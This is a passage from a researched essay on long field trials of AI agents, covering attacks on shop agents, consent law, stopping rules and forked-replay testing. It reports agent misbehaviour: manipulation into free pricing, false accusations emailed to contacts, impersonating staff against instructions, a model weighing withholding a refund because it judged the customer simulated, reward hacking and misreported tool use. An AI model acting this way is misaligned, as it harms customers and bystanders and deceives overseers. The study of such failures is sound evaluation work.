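Reweighting also assumes that half of all attacks will keep succeeding, but attackers learn. The journalist who defeated the second Claudius had practised on the first, and once a trick works, it may work almost every time for anyone who copies it. Real attackers may also have stronger motives than an employee who wants a cheap tungsten cube. They can prepare for weeks, or wait until the agent controls something worth stealing.

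The formula also treats each request as separate. When one journalist got Claudius to set all prices to zero, every honest customer received free goods too. Researchers who counted those sales as ordinary failures would have blamed the agent's everyday judgement for the effects of one attack. Cutting the number of attackers from 20 to two wouldn't cut the damage by 90% if either of the two could also get all prices set to zero.

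### Recording intent and separating the tests

Any correction depends on knowing who was attacking. Participants could record their tricks in a log that the agent can't read, as long as they can do so afterwards and without blame. This works for playful colleagues but not for thieves. Software can flag suspicious conversations, though it makes some errors. Identifying attackers matters for training as well as measurement. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a classifier of unsafe text had an error rate of 4% when all its training labels came from helpful people and 31% when half came from trolls. Removing the trolls' data reduced it to 8%.

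Researchers can also test attacks and ordinary use separately. NIST told one group of testers to break an application's rules and another to get information they wanted. It also asked the attackers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, a count missing from *Agents of Chaos*. In the published examples, annotators gave the attackers' sessions slightly higher risk scores for all three applications, by 0.46 points or less.

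In a long trial, attacks can affect later tests by leaving behind false rules, unpaid credits and a habit of scoring customers. Researchers should therefore run the ordinary period first, or restore the agent's records before it begins. They could also avoid the problem by running two machines side by side, provided that the machines don't share customers or notes.

Trials could also recruit a wider range of participants. Staff at AI companies are unusually able and eager to trick agents. A trial could add offices where people mainly want to buy lunch, along with a few paid attackers who may keep part of what they win. The prize would make the attackers' motives more like a thief's, and new recruits could replace those who get bored.

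Researchers should report both failure rates, with the number of attempts behind each, so that a hospital or a public website can apply its own estimate of how many people will attack. They should also report how often the agent refuses reasonable requests. Before the forged documents arrived, the second Claudius turned down special orders as well as price cuts, and refusing a special order would have failed an honest customer who wanted a particular brand of tea.

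## Consent, bystanders and limits on harm

Long trials tend to affect more bystanders, people who did not agree to take part, than short evaluations do. Bystanders include a job applicant who may not know that their phone interview with an agent is part of an experiment, and a neighbour's child whose voice a home robot picks up. The staff who teased the office vending machines, by contrast, knew they were part of an experiment. People who sign a consent form for a long trial also know less about what they are agreeing to than people who sign one for a short evaluation.

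### Why one signature may not be enough

Researchers can tell a volunteer almost everything that will happen in a one-hour laboratory session. A long trial is partly a search for problems nobody has predicted, so its consent form cannot list them all. Researchers can only warn volunteers that unforeseen problems are possible and explain who will watch for them.

The system may also change after people have signed, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI updated its default model in October 2025.

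Taking part in a trial can also make it harder to leave. In the four-week companion trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants grew sadder about the conversations ending as the month went on. They also earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks. Such bonuses reduce dropout, but a participant who feels uneasy in the third week and quits loses money as well as the chatbot.

Researchers can ask for consent more than once. If a family is trying a kitchen assistant for three months, the researchers could ask again after four weeks, when the family has seen what the assistant records, and before any update that lets it do something new, such as order groceries. A family that refuses the update could keep the old version or leave with full pay. Each request also reminds people that researchers are watching, which may change how they behave, so asking every day would damage the trial.

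### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing on AI systems that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, according to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. *Article 60* of the Act allows developers to test high-risk systems on people before release if the developers meet certain conditions. High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products and systems for listed uses, such as recruitment.

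The developer must first write a plan that covers the trial's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. Developers must also register the trial in an EU database, but those supplying police and migration authorities use a section closed to the public. A trial may last only as long as necessary, up to a maximum of six months. The developer can extend it by another six months after notifying the authority and explaining why.

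To get consent under Article 61, developers must tell people the trial's purpose, its possible inconveniences and how long they will take part, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. They must also explain how to refuse, withdraw and have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. The consent must be dated and documented, and each participant gets a copy. Agreeing to take part is separate from agreeing to the use of personal data.

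Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the developer to delete their data permanently. This protects them, but withdrawals can bias the results as dropout does, and deletion also removes any earlier records of failures. A developer could at least publish the number of withdrawals.

The system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must also be reversible. An employer can reconsider an application that an AI system wrongly rejected, but only until it hires someone else. After a serious incident, the developer must report it to the authority and reduce the danger immediately. If the developer can't do so, it must suspend or end the trial. Authorities can inspect a trial without warning, and the developer is liable for damage under existing law.

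An exception applies in law enforcement, where developers can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The trial must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU published changes to these rules on 24 July 2026, and they took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Article 60 had covered only the listed uses, and it now also covers some regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states choose whether to permit trials of other products, such as cars, aircraft and machinery. The table compares the two articles, using the amending text on EUR-Lex.

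| Safeguard | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Testing plan | Authority approves it | Developer and authority agree on it |
| Registration in the EU database | Required | Not required by this article |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| Consent and withdrawal | Required | Required |
| Incident reporting | Required | Required |
| Reversible decisions | Required | Not required by this article |

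Dropping the reversibility requirement makes sense for a car, because nobody can undo a late decision to brake. But it removes a safeguard from the trials where harm may be hardest to repair, so those trials rely more on the plan and on human oversight. Member states must still ensure a high level of protection, and they could add their own requirements.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in *Article 61*. The amendments left that date unchanged but postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk also take effect on those later dates, which may leave some doubt about how strictly Article 60 binds developers in the meantime.

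Most long trials of chatbots and home robots would probably fall outside these articles. Daily use alone does not make a companion chatbot high-risk. The Stockholm café is a closer case because recruitment is a listed use. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café's agent screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers. But the café opened in April, before the articles applied.

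### What US rules leave to companies

In the United States, the main federal rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, require ethics review and, in most cases, informed consent for research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Separate rules cover clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices. A company that pays for its own trial of a shop agent or a home robot usually falls outside both sets of rules.

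In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users for a week to find out whether other people's moods affected theirs. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, but the university's review board decided that the study didn't need its approval because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

The Common Rule also exempts some harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree beforehand, but only if the experiment is brief. An hour with a chatbot might qualify, but a month probably wouldn't. The rule also requires researchers, where appropriate, to promise to tell participants about significant new findings that could affect their willingness to continue. Article 61 doesn't explicitly require this, though a long trial is especially likely to produce such findings.

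Companies are still subject to consumer protection, employment and safety law, and some states go further. Maryland applies the federal standards to human research regardless of funding. Even so, a university with a federal grant would normally need a review board's approval to put a talking robot in 20 homes, while a start-up could sell the same robot to 20,000 families and study them under its terms of service.

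### The Reddit experiment

Ethics review doesn't guarantee that researchers will ask for consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that a model had written them, although the forum's rules required it. Some comments presented their author as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

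The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after finishing it, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

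The researchers argued that people would have reacted differently if they had known they were talking to AI, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that society needs to know how persuasive such systems are. The first point is plausible. Someone running a real influence campaign wouldn't disclose the AI, so an experiment with full disclosure wouldn't measure how persuasive such a campaign would be.

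But researchers can hide which comments come from AI without hiding the experiment. They could recruit forum users who agree that some of their discussions over the next two months will be with a model, and tell them afterwards which ones. Volunteers might be more suspicious than usual at first, but this would probably fade. The researchers could also bar the model from inventing trauma and measure how persuasive it still was. OpenAI had already studied the same question in a closed setting, by asking human evaluators to compare AI and human replies to posts from the forum. This short evaluation could not show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but it didn't deceive anyone on the forum.

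### Visitors, neighbours and other road users

In a live-in trial, one person may sign for a device that everyone in the home has to live with. Researchers can ask every adult in the household for consent and every child for assent, meaning agreement in terms the child can understand. Visitors are harder to ask, but a notice by the door, a light that shows when the microphone is on and a mute button would help. The trial would lose information whenever the family muted the device. For example, if they muted a smart speaker when guests came, researchers could not find out whether it would mistake a visiting daughter's "yes" for her father's answer.

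Akinrintoyo and Salomons reduced the privacy problem in their week-long dementia trial by recording no video and keeping all data in the home. This also helped protect the privacy of relatives and friends who sometimes joined the sessions. The robot's microphone still picked up their speech as well as the participant's.

The EU's consent rule may not cover a visitor who is merely overheard. The AI Act defines the subject of a real-world test as a person who participates in it, and being overheard arguably isn't participating. Data protection law still applies to recordings of the visitor's voice, and the duties to report serious incidents and pay for damage aren't limited to people who signed up.

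Agents with email can affect people who have no other contact with the trial. The café agent in Stockholm wrote to city officials under its employees' names, and an agent in *Agents of Chaos* emailed a false accusation to all its contacts. Anthropic and Andon Labs avoided this in the first phase of their office shop by giving the agent an email tool that couldn't reach outsiders, but this also prevented them from seeing how real wholesalers would treat the agent. A compromise would be to let the agent write to anyone but have a person approve the first message to each new contact.

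A company testing driverless taxis on public roads can't ask every cyclist for consent. A public authority has to decide on their behalf whether to allow the trial, and it can require incident reports and keep the power to suspend the trial. This is weaker than consent because a cyclist can't withdraw without leaving the road. That is a reason to accept less risk for bystanders than for volunteers, who can weigh the benefits and leave. But delaying a trial can also harm bystanders if the taxis would have been safer than human drivers.

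### Guarantees for staff in the San Francisco store

The two full-time workers in Andon Labs' San Francisco store took part in a trial as a condition of their job. According to Lichtenberg, they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company said that "for now" no one's "livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

These protections cover what the agent could most easily harm, such as wages after a bad month of sales. They do not guarantee anyone's job, and people at the lab approved the agent's recommendation to dismiss a worker. Human review probably reduces the risk of an arbitrary decision, but this review was not fully independent, because the lab had prompted the agent to consider whether the worker was a good fit. A reviewer from outside the company would have been a stronger safeguard.

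The agent also did not always tell applicants it was an AI, so some could not give informed consent at the start. Someone who needs work may feel unable to refuse even when fully informed. A fairer arrangement would offer the same job under a human manager to anyone who later wanted to leave the experiment.

Swedish labour authorities inspected the café, and it passed. An outside inspection is useful evidence about working conditions, but one visit can't show whether the agent's scheduling or discipline will still be fair six months later.

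### Support in a companion trial

Kirk and colleagues had approval from bodies at the UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. They gave participants weekly educational material related to their conversations and a button for ending a conversation and reporting harm. They also excluded volunteers who failed tests of attention and engagement. Such screening protects data quality more than it protects vulnerable people, who may be attentive and highly engaged.

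Their results show why support was needed. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show falling liking and rising wanting. About 800 people had a warm model, so the trial may have caused roughly 35 extra cases of this possible warning sign. Of the participants, 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study, but the researchers had deliberately exposed people to something they suspected might be harmful, as a drug trial does when it tests for side effects.

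The harm button depended on people noticing a problem and deciding to report it. Someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot may not see that as harm. The researchers already asked about sadness every Friday, so those running a similar trial could also call anyone whose reported sadness rises sharply for two weeks in a row.

### Consent when a participant has dementia

Akinrintoyo and Salomons recruited people with a clinical diagnosis of dementia who could still give informed consent. Care managers from memory clinics and independent living centres advised them on whom to approach. When a participant's caregiver was a spouse or partner, the caregiver's consent supported the participant's own but did not replace it.

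This approach respects the participants' wishes. But it leaves out people with more severe dementia, who may have the most trouble with the robot, so the results can't show how well it would work for them. A longer trial would also need to check whether participants could still consent, because someone who understood the study at the start may not understand it months later.

Family members can influence the decision to take part. Four of the nine participants joined mainly because relatives wanted to help them. Those four completed an average of 2.3 sessions, compared with 4.4 for the other five. Some people may have agreed to a robot they did not much want. But one of the four had an unreliable internet connection, and another lived alone and needed help to start a session, so the comparison is weak evidence. Low use would still have been a good reason for a researcher to ask the participant,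 without the family present, whether they wanted to continue.

### The robot that families kept

In most trials, researchers eventually take the device away or switch off the service. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) studied what families did with a robot they could keep. In 2021 they had followed 20 Toronto-area families who had bought Luka, a robot that reads picture books aloud to young children. Four years later they interviewed 19 of the families, and 18 still had the robot.

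Most of the children had outgrown the books, and use had fallen sharply after the first year. Families now kept Luka as a memento, played music on it or gave it to a younger sibling. Twelve of the 19 described an emotional attachment to it. One boy had burst into tears when the battery ran out, shouting, "He's dead! We killed him!" His parents plugged the robot in and kept it charged from then on.

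If the researchers had lent the robots and collected them after six months, some of these children would probably have been upset. The result may not apply to most loans, because families who buy a robot are likely to be keener on it, and people often keep things they have paid for. A family can also keep a robot on a shelf without feeling strongly about it. But the result shows that low use near the end of a trial doesn't mean a child will be happy to give the robot up.

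Zhao and McEwen obtained the parents' consent and the children's assent for the interviews, and had support ready in case the subject upset anyone. One child became tearful while remembering how much they used to love Luka, and the researchers took a break.

Adults can also find the end of a trial unpleasant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of participants who used the coldest model felt worse after saying goodbye to it, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. At the end of the study, the researchers explained its purpose to all participants and gave them information about relationships with AI.

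Researchers should plan how a trial will end before it begins. They can tell a child from the start when the robot will leave, or let the family keep it. If the family keeps it, the researchers should remove their own access to its microphone and data, and the robot has to keep working. Luka's basic functions didn't depend on the company's servers, so families could still use it after software support had ended. A robot that gets every sentence from an online language model would stop talking when the company closed the service.

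### A stopping rule for 50 homes

Researchers also need to decide in advance how much harm should end a trial. Otherwise they may explain away each harmful event as it happens, especially after months of work.

Suppose a team puts a robot in 50 homes for 12 weeks, which gives 600 household-weeks. The team decides to tolerate one serious event, such as a fall over the robot that needs hospital treatment, per 1,000 household-weeks, or about one per home every 19 years. At that rate, it should expect 0.6 events during the trial.

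If events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the chance of at least three events is 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2). For μ = 0.6, this is about 2%. If the robot is five times as dangerous, μ is 3 and the chance rises to about 58%. The table compares this rule with stricter ones.

| The trial stops at | Chance of stopping at the tolerable rate | Chance of stopping at five times that rate |
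|---|---|---|
| The first event | 45% | 95% |
| The second event | 12% | 80% |
| The third event | 2% | 58% |

A rule of stopping at the third serious event would rarely cut short a trial of an acceptable robot, but it would fail to stop a trial of the dangerous one about 42% of the time. The trial is too small to tell the two robots apart reliably. The dangerous robot would cause about one serious event every four weeks across all 50 homes, so the third would come on average around week 12, when the trial is already ending.

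Unreported events weaken the rule further. If families report only half of the events, the team can expect to hear of 1.5 from the dangerous robot, and the chance of stopping at the third report falls to 19%. A weekly phone call to each home might therefore improve safety more than a stricter threshold would.

A larger trial can distinguish the two robots more reliably. With 200 homes, a rule that ends the trial at the seventh serious event would stop the acceptable robot about 1% of the time and the dangerous one about 95% of the time. But by then seven people would have suffered a serious event, instead of three.

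One solution is to pause at the first event and stop at the third. During the pause, the team would find out what happened and restart only if the robot was not responsible or they had fixed the fault. Even with an acceptable robot, 45% of trials would pause, but this might delay the study by a few days rather than end it. In a trial under Article 60, the developer could not wait for a third event anyway, because each serious incident requires immediate action.

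The cause of a fall can matter more than the number of falls. If a software update makes every robot ignore the top of a staircase, one fall is reason to stop all 50, since the falls would no longer be independent. A death that a robot may have caused is also reason to stop them all. But elderly people also fall in homes without robots, so a team that counts every fall needs to know how many to expect without the robot. Otherwise, it may stop a trial of a harmless robot.

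### When researchers should step in

Most failures are less serious than this, and researchers can often anticipate them. If they step in, they protect people but can't learn what would have happened otherwise. Even support can affect the results. The weekly educational material that Kirk and colleagues provided may have made participants more cautious about their chatbot, so people who don't receive such material might become more attached.

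Suppose a researcher reads the logs of the medication-reminder speaker and finds that the elderly man did not take a dose. The researcher should phone him at once, because he may miss another dose if the researcher waits to see whether his daughter notices the mistake that evening. After the call, nobody will learn whether she would have noticed, but the researcher can record the event as a failure by the speaker and study her response separately, using a reminder for a vitamin tablet that he can safely miss.

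Researchers can often protect people without losing much information when an agent's decisions take effect through software. They can let the agent write a dismissal letter or place an order, record the action, and hold it until a person has checked it. The record shows what the agent would have done, but not what would have followed, such as how the worker would have responded or whether the agent would have corrected itself the next day.

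Withholding help that might work is harder to justify. In Penda's first clinic trial, the software produced alerts that half of the clinicians could not see. This was reasonable while nobody knew whether the alerts improved care, because they could also have distracted or misled clinicians. If early results had shown that patients were dying because alerts were hidden, the researchers should have switched them on for everyone, even though this would have ended the comparison.

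Researchers should write down before the trial which events they will prevent, which they will only record, and who decides in unclear cases. They can let a bad order of napkins go through, because the company can afford it and the mistake may reveal something about the agent's memory. A person should intervene at once in cases of physical danger, a lost job or a message to a stranger in distress. The published results should count each intervention as a failure that the system did not resolve alone. Otherwise, a trial with 30 interventions and no injuries would look as safe as one that needed no interventions.

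## Turning a field failure into a repeatable test

A failure in a field trial shows that something can go wrong, but usually not how often, because it happened once and researchers can't recreate the same people and circumstances. They can repeat a simulation thousands of times, but a model may treat it as a test and behave differently. Andon Labs has tried to address both problems by copying an agent from a real business and repeating one moment of its work in simulation.

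### A refund for a simulated customer

During a Vending-Bench simulation, a customer asked Claude Fable 5 for a refund on a defective item. In a 2026 talk, Petersson of Andon Labs reported that the model considered skipping the payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". He did not say that it refused the refund. When a model treats its situation as a test, which researchers call simulation awareness, its behavior can change.

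The remark may reveal little about how Fable 5 would treat a real person, since keeping the money hurts nobody if the customer isn't real. But it may also have been an excuse. Andon Labs has found that models tend to rationalise profitable bad behaviour, so Fable 5 might have found a different justification with a real customer. When Claude Opus 4.6 considered withholding $3.50 in the same benchmark, its quoted reasoning mentioned bad reviews and the chance that the customer would give up, but not a simulation. To find out whether Fable 5 acted as it did because it believed the customer was simulated, researchers would need to repeat the refund request in a setting that the model believes is real.

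### Copying an agent with its history

Researchers use forked replay to try to turn a field failure into a repeatable test. They choose a moment in the work of an agent deployed in the real world, such as the arrival of a customer's message, and save what the agent had then, including its past conversations, notes and records. They also copy its surroundings, such as its email and staff chat, so that the copied agent can continue from that moment in simulation without affecting anything outside it. Because a language model's replies vary even when its input stays the same, the researchers run the simulation many times from the saved moment, with the original model or with others.

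Andon Labs first needed to turn a field failure into a repeatable test at one of its radio stations, where AI hosts choose what to broadcast. In June 2026 a host called DJ Gemini apologised on air for playing a listener's request for "Erika", the best-known marching song of the Nazi-era German army. The company replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. According to Petersson, Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash played it in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time.

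The replays also cast doubt on the host's explanation. In its apology, DJ Gemini said the song had slipped through as supposed folk music. But in some replays, Gemini noted in its reasoning that the song had a troubled history and needed great care, then played it anyway. A filter that only supplied the song's history would not have prevented the failure in those replays.

Twenty-five runs give only rough rates. If Gemini played the song 13 times, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 72%. For the two models that always refused, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12% on how often they would play it. These figures also describe one request at one moment. Repeating that request has the same limitation as spending 56 hours in one home, which reveals less than spending an hour in each of 56 homes. The 25 replays of the "Erika" request don't show how often a model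 would play other extremist songs, or the same song for a listener who asked differently.

Andon Labs could also have sent the same request to each model without any history. If Gemini still played the song half the time, an ordinary ten-minute test would have been enough to find the failure. If it played the song much less often, something in the station's history probably made the failure more likely.

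Replays could separate causes in the same way in other cases. The café agent in Stockholm wrote to officials under a colleague's name after staff had told it to stop using their names. Researchers could make copies of the agent as it was just before it wrote that message, and put the staff's instruction back into the context window of half of them. If those copies impersonated a colleague just as often as the rest, forgetting the instruction would be a poor explanation for the behavior.

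The method works best for failures that depend on a single decision, because once the copied agent has acted, the researchers have to simulate how people respond. At the real station, listeners objected and the host apologised. A simulated audience might complain sooner, or never, so the replays can't show how long the host would have gone on playing such songs.

### How far simulation awareness has been measured

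Petersson said that forking "dramatically" reduces simulation awareness, and that a model can't possibly detect the simulation in the first few turns. This is plausible, because almost all the information the agent has at that stage comes from the real business, but he gave no figures. On stage, he asked a fresh copy of the San Francisco store's agent whether it thought it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store. One answer can't show how much awareness has fallen, and a model that suspected a test could have given the same answer.

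The AI system may also become more likely to recognize the simulation the longer it runs. Suppose each simulated message has a 2% chance of giving the simulation away. The chance that at least one message has done so is about 10% after five messages and about 87% after 100.

OpenAI has measured awareness in a closely related method. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a model write the next reply. To measure awareness, they compared these replies with real use and with ordinary tests, all using GPT-5.2.

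| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulated reply | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of GPT-5.2 labelled the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| The model's reasoning discussed how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

By these measures, the simulated conversations looked much like real use. But only the last reply in each was simulated, so the text contained little evidence of the simulation. The results support Petersson's claim about the first turns, but they don't test a copied shop that runs for weeks.

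Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses during coding work. A judge model that compared real and simulated versions of the same work picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

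A more realistic test doesn't always change the result. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. This raised the share of its audits that passed for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) did not change significantly. The audits were still fairly easy to recognise, so a difference might appear only when they are harder to tell from real use.

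### Checking the forecasts against later use

Williams and colleagues also used OpenAI's method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with what happened after its release. They revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. Andon Labs has not reported a check of this kind.

The forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, but they were more useful when behaviour changed. Of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the closer estimate in eight.

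The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. A forked replay of a shop could have the same problem if its copied till or email behaved differently from the originals. It would also need many saved moments to find rare failures, since OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages.

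### ARIA, FRAME and Singapore's guidance

The US standards agency, NIST, has tried to combine laboratory and field evidence without copying an agent's history. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests the same chat application in three ways. Model testing checks whether the application does what it should, red teaming has people try to break its rules, and field testing has people use it for ordinary purposes. The risk scores from the 2025 pilot can be used to compare attacks with ordinary use, but the sessions were too short to compare the first week of use with the tenth.

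Schwartz and Waters propose to do this on a larger scale through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). Thousands of people would work through realistic scenarios remotely and report where they corrected the system, worked around it or gave up. Software would run the same scenarios as scripted chats, so researchers could measure what real users add. The results would go into regular public indicators, such as how much work people have to redo.

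FRAME has a design, but its infrastructure is still under development. Participants would perform assigned tasks, with harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so each session would be a short evaluation. Schwartz and Waters also plan repeated waves of studies, which could reveal changing habits if the same people returned.

Singapore's AI safety institute has concentrated on testing whole systems, not just the models inside them. Its paper *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends accessing the system as users do, with its real safeguards, tools and memory of earlier interactions, but isolating it from live services. A forked replay needs much the same setup. The institute also recommends retesting unacceptable failures until developers have fixed them, and keeping sets of tests to rerun after release.

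Singapore's work includes a starter kit for testers, a joint exercise on agents with South Korea's institute and a pilot scheme for testing real applications. The institute says that results from different deployments are still hard to compare.

### Could longer simulations replace field trials?

Simulated users don't get bored or hurt, and they can give an agent a year of history in days. Simulations have also predicted some real failures. Vending-Bench agents sent escalating emails to the authorities and neglected their own notes before agents in real businesses did similar things. If simulations keep improving, a developer might reasonably question whether following 30 households for six months is worthwhile.

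Much of the improvement in repeatable tests comes from field trials. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said that real customers were the main reason the office shop did worse than the simulated one. Andon Labs then used lessons from its real machines to make Vending-Bench 2 more lifelike, according to Futurism. OpenAI's forecasts also depended on recent real use, and their average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones.

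Simulated users also can't show how quickly real people change. Suppose a carmaker simulates a month of driving with partial automation and assumes that drivers look away 10% more each week. The simulated drivers will look away more, but only because the carmaker built in that assumption. It needs a trial with real drivers to find out whether 10% is right.

Simulations can make some field trials unnecessary. Once a trial has revealed a failure and a simulation reproduces it at a similar rate, developers can test fixes in the simulation. They would then need further trials mainly to look for new failures and to check that the simulation still matches real use.

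Tests run entirely in the real world have their own problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The company's page lists 15 businesses, which had made 12 sales in total and had all lost money. The business with the smallest loss, $18, had no sales. With so few customers, a ranking by profit mostly rewards models for spending little.

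### Does a six-month trial describe a retired system?

Developers now replace models so quickly that a long trial may end with a different model than it started with. The agent in Andon Labs' San Francisco store ran on three Claude models between March and June 2026. A buyer who reads the results a year later will probably choose among models that were never in the trial.

Some findings don't depend much on the model, however. Clinicians at Penda missed alerts because they wrote their notes after the patient had left, and a better model would not have changed that. Drivers learned to satisfy a steering-wheel sensor, and they could do the same with newer software unless the carmaker also changed the sensor.

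Rates of misbehaviour can also carry over from one model to the next. In nine of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the variation while a model was in service.

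For failures that do depend on the model, researchers can rerun the same situation with a new model. If a trial saved 40 moments at which an agent failed, running each one 25 times would take 1,000 runs, which a team could probably finish in days. They should do this even when the new model seems better overall, because progress isn't steady. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7, which Petersson attributes to Anthropic's removal of some training in business skills.

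Putting a new model in an old situation is still an imperfect test, because the model inherits another model's decisions, as the café's later model did. The saved moments also can't reveal mistakes that only the new model would make. A company that changes models therefore needs to watch the new one in ordinary use, though it can start with the failures it already knows about. Ho and colleagues similarly argue for ongoing evaluation that combines pilots, randomised trials and monitoring, instead of a single test before purchase.

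Buyers need permission to run such tests. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that forbade any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations.
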